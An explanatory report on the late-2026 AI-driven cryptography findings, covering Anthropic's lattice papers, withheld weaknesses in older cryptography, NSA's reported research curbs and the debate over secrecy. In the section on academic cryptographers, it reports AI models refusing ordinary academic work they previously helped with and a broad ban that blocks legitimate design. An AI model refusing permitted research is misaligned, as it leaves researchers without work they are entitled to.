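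Publishing these findings was a fairly easy decision, because nobody can carry out the attack and engineers benefit from hearing about doubts before they finish installing lattice cryptography everywhere. Publication does let hostile researchers try to improve the attack, which CIRG expects someone to do soon, but it also lets everyone else look for better replacements. The group recommended continuing the transition, using the highest security level each application can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can quickly swap one method for another.

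### The withheld weaknesses

The secret findings concern cryptography already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of it while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so correcting code will not remove them. The companies propose moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics.

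They also stated that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not name the affected systems and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, thinks the flaws probably affect the older systems that post-quantum cryptography is meant to replace. That follows from the companies' advice. Outsiders have published more specific guesses, but neither the companies nor the government has confirmed any.

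It is unclear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, other laboratories with similar models could probably find them too. If not, there may be more to discover. A cryptographic commitment, like the ones Anthropic published for software flaws, would let each company prove later what it had known, but the companies do not mention one in their statement.

### From private briefing to public alarm

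News about the two sets of findings came out in the following order:

- **16 November:** Anthropic privately shared its lattice results with several outside cryptographers. It also told the US government before publishing, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.
- **26 November:** *Nature* ran a story speculating about a cryptographic breakthrough. Shortly before Anthropic published, a cryptic post on X pointed readers to the review group's new website, which listed respected cryptographers and promised a statement. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, describes how this made the rumours worse.
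- **30 November:** Anthropic published the lattice papers, and the review group published its assessment.
- **2 December:** The NSA told owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries by AI companies. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reproduces part of the notice. The NSA also issued a statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's advice.
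- **3 December:** NIST issued its own statement. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery.
- **5 December:** Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement about the withheld weaknesses.
- **6 December:** Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules for AI research on cryptography.
- **8 December:** The NSA defended its work with AI laboratories. By then Anthropic had also restricted how its customers could use its models for cryptography.

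### How officials described the threat

Between 2 and 5 December, the agencies and companies described the danger in four different ways.

| Source | The threat | NIST's post-quantum standards |
|---|---|---|
| NSA notice, in Tsai | "a significant threat", together with quantum computing | Systems should adopt them faster |
| ONCD, NSA, and CISA | No "immediate and widespread threat" | The country should adopt them faster |
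| NIST (2026) | No rating | "remains confident" in their security |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | Unaffected |

These descriptions are compatible. National security systems carry information that may have to stay secret for decades, so a weakness that nobody can exploit this year could still be serious for them. A shopper's card payment needs protection for a much shorter time. But the NSA combined the new discoveries with the old worry about quantum computers, so a reader could not tell how much each contributed. The three agencies' wording was also consistent with a threat that was immediate but narrow. The companies' later statement seems to rule that out for the general public.

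NIST's statement was the hardest to interpret. The agency said it had assessed the research Anthropic had reported and was still confident in its standards. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, independent security expert Soghoian (2026) concluded that the statement appeared to refer to the published lattice papers and did not address the secret findings. Soghoian also complained that NIST named no algorithms and did not link to the statement from its home page. NIST did promise an earlier timetable for retiring the older methods.

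### What the NSA reportedly asked for

The press accounts became stronger over about a week. On 30 November, The Information reported that OpenAI had recently paused work that might lead to cryptographic breakthroughs. On 3 December, the *New York Times* reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work at the NSA's request. On 4 December, the *Financial Times* reported that the agency wanted any further work confined to small teams cooperating with it (Grubbs, 2026, *Un cri de cœur chiffré*). On 6 December, Axios reported that the laboratories had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*).

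Reuters provided the most detail. Its report, carried by Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relied on two anonymous sources. They said that Google had also paused its research, in November, and one said that Anthropic had been waiting since October. The NSA had shared proposed rules with the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances to do sensitive cryptography work.
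- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would see any significant code-breaking discovery first.

Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. Under the voluntary system of the 1980s, the NSA reviewed finished papers and authors could ignore its advice. A clearance requirement would go much further, because it would restrict who could do the research. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

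Other writers made the NSA's request sound like a command. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, wrote that an order arrived in the week of the public warnings, but also that the pauses began in October and November after a request. Soghoian cited Reuters in writing that the NSA had already shut down the research, but Reuters's sources had described pauses at the agency's request. A company may find it hard to refuse an NSA request, but the difference matters because a company that agreed voluntarily could presumably change its mind.

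Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause, so the evidence for one comes mainly from anonymous sources, although several news organisations reported it. The companies said that they test their models' cryptographic abilities to give defenders time to act, and that they had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They also endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. According to Grubbs, the NSA said on 8 December that its work with the laboratories was meant to protect them from foreign spies, and denied trying to slow technological progress.

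### The case for secrecy during the switch

The agencies have not published a detailed case for limiting research. In their joint statement, ONCD, NSA, and CISA emphasised cooperation between government and industry, and warned that criminals and foreign adversaries would inevitably use advanced AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested that the ability to break encryption might be reserved for government institutions and national laboratories.

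The argument for keeping the method secret is strong at first. An attacker could use a published method immediately, while defenders need years to replace the affected systems. Defenders also don't need to know the method. Someone repairing a software flaw has to know where it is, but a bank can install post-quantum cryptography without knowing what is wrong with its current cryptography.

But a slow replacement also means that the secret has to last a long time. For illustration, this table assumes that somebody hostile has the same chance of finding a withheld weakness every year. The lowest rate is close to RAND's estimate for software flaws before AI.

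| Chance of rediscovery each year | Chance the secret lasts four years, to the end of 2030 | Chance it lasts nine years, to the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 78% | 57% |
| 20% | 41% | 13% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.2% |

Nobody has published a real rate for mathematical weaknesses. One of Reuters' sources noted that some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones, which makes the top row look optimistic. A Chinese laboratory might not find the weaknesses that quickly, since its researchers would have to look in the right place and use enough computing power. Withholding the method is still worthwhile because it would protect people until somebody else made the discovery, but it doesn't justify delaying the replacement of the old cryptography.

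### The case for continuing the research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won computer science's highest honour, the Turing Award, for work on the foundations of cryptography, distinguishes between keeping a discovery secret and stopping the search for others. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, especially when people need time to assess a discovery and protect themselves. But she argues that slowing research would leave defenders less prepared and would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the subject, though other cryptographers make the same argument.

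Her position accounts well for the possibility that others will find the same weaknesses independently. If American laboratories stop looking, they will not know how easily a rival could find a weakness, or whether the replacement standards have one too. The second question is urgent because organisations are hurrying to install those standards. One of Reuters' sources complained that leading American companies were at a virtual standstill just as attention had turned to weaknesses in long-standing algorithms.

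Goldwasser's article is less helpful about how long to keep a discovery secret. A deadline like the ones for software flaws would expire years before most people had switched to a replacement system. Continued research would also give laboratories more dangerous secrets to guard. As a partial answer, CIRG asks laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they made. Reports of failed attacks give criminals little to use and help engineers choose a replacement. But if a laboratory published a list of every system that had resisted its attacks, readers would soon notice which ones were missing and might suspect that those were weak.

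*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) gives historical reasons to keep outsiders involved. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys the government would hold. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually abandoned the plan. Later, the NSA secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating cryptographic keys, which NIST withdrew after the agency's role became public in 2013. In both cases, the public would have been worse off if only people approved by the NSA had been able to examine the technology.

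That history also makes the NSA's proposed first look at discoveries controversial. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it may sometimes prefer that weak cryptography stay in use. Soghoian told Reuters that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". In this case the NSA publicly urged people to replace the affected cryptography, which it probably would not have done if it had only wanted to exploit the weaknesses. But it is unclear from the notice whether the NSA already knew about them.

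### Who should explain the danger, and when

Knodel argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. On 3 December she praised the review group and wished that everyone had waited for its assessment instead of passing on breathless speculation. She thought the public was largely fine, since experts had already prepared to replace broken algorithms. The lattice findings support her argument, because the cryptographers needed only two weeks to assess them and their conclusion was much less alarming than the rumours.

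Her advice is harder to apply to the withheld weaknesses, which the companies had not yet described when she wrote. Nobody has promised a date for publishing them. Waiting two weeks for an expert assessment is reasonable, but waiting until everyone has switched could take a decade. In that time, other people might find the weaknesses and secretly use them. A rule about waiting needs an end date, or at least an event that triggers publication, such as evidence that an attacker has made the same discovery.

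Soghoian would instead brief cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST rather than the NSA speaking for the government. He understands that the people who know about the weaknesses have promised secrecy and may lose access to further information if they speak publicly. Independent experts have therefore been unable to tell the public how worried to be. He fears that organisations will panic and rush their upgrades, which could cost more and disable important systems.

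Briefing more people makes a leak more likely, and the unilateralist's curse suggests that the most confident person may decide to publish alone. An honest expert may also struggle to say which systems to replace first without revealing where the weakness is. But a small group like the one that assessed the lattice papers could publish how urgent it judges the problem to be without describing it. The group could also advise the government on how easily others might make the discovery, and the government has reason to get that advice from someone other than the companies. Of the proposals so far, this one would probably have prevented the most confusion at the lowest risk.

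### Academic cryptographers and Anthropic's new limits

Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer, fears that restrictions will do the most harm outside the AI companies. He reports that colleagues found AI models refusing ordinary academic work that the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions, while small firms and independent researchers go without. He thinks some academics will eventually move abroad and others will join AI laboratories, where their work will be increasingly secret. The NSA could then gain the control over public cryptography research that it has sought at various times over half a century.

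While he was writing, Anthropic banned customers from using its models to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems that cryptography relies on. The ban covers everyone, including security professionals Anthropic has vetted for other sensitive work. The company acknowledged that its safeguards might also block the design of new cryptography and some related mathematics. Customers can still use the models to add encryption to an app and to look for bugs in cryptographic software.

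Anthropic expects the new safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but these may be a large share of cryptographers' sessions. If one session in 10,000 involved cryptography research, for example, 0.006% of all sessions would equal 60% of the cryptography sessions.

The restrictions could delay the switch they are supposed to protect, because AI could help engineers find vulnerable systems, compare replacements and check new designs for mistakes. They also do little to stop a foreign laboratory with its own model from rediscovering the weaknesses. They are more useful against a criminal who has no comparable model and could not do the mathematics alone. Anthropic might preserve that benefit through managed access, by letting known cryptographers apply for an exemption as it does for researchers who look for software flaws. Grubbs' warning about the long term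 is more speculative, since the new limits were only days old and nobody outside the government knew how far its own rules would go.

A company can impose such limits on its own product without a new law. Congress refused to restrict cryptographic research around 1980, when researchers could work with pencil and paper. Researchers who now depend on a few companies' models can lose much of their ability to work if those companies change their terms.

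### What partial disclosure achieved

The public warnings persuaded several organisations to move faster, without anyone having to publish an attack. Google and Mozilla brought forward their plans. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, and their critical systems sooner. The older concern about quantum computers had been public for three decades without producing the same urgency, so the agencies probably needed to mention the new discoveries.

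Mentioning the weaknesses also let capable rivals know that there was something to find, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms. Outsiders then searched the official documents for clues. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods that are not approved for national security systems, and some readers took the list as a hint about what the weaknesses were. Matishak and Martin noted that the NSA did not say in the guidance that anyone had broken or weakened those methods.

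The most avoidable confusion was between the two sets of findings. On 2 December Otto wrote that the NSA's notice followed Anthropic's disclosures about lattices. A reader could easily have concluded that the government was urging a quick move to standards that AI had just weakened. Matishak and Martin more cautiously noted that the NSA had referred to several companies and had not changed its advice on lattice standards. Goldwasser stated on 4 December that the findings were distinct, and the two companies confirmed it the next day. The original notice could have made this clear in one sentence without helping an attacker.

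Investors also reacted badly. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value, according to Wheatley. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had posted that the company had been briefed on something that was a big deal, but that he could not give all the details yet. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was at risk. This was sensible advice for anyone planning an upgrade, but it could sound like confirmation that both had failed. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said that people were reading too much into the warnings and that the switch was a strategic priority, not an emergency.

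Experts without access to the secret could do little to settle the matter. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite of King's College London said that no public information showed which of several possible explanations was correct. He took some reassurance from the advice, because people with full information still seemed to trust post-quantum cryptography. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but said that businesses should move quickly anyway.

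Reports disagreed even about the existing deadlines. Otto reported that an executive order in June had moved the federal deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin reported that agencies still had until 2035 to finish, and that the earlier dates applied only to their most important systems. Their account fits NIST's October plan better. NIST's promised new timetable could give organisations clear dates without explaining how anyone would attack the old systems. But if it retires one method much sooner than the others, attackers will have a good idea of which method to search for weaknesses.
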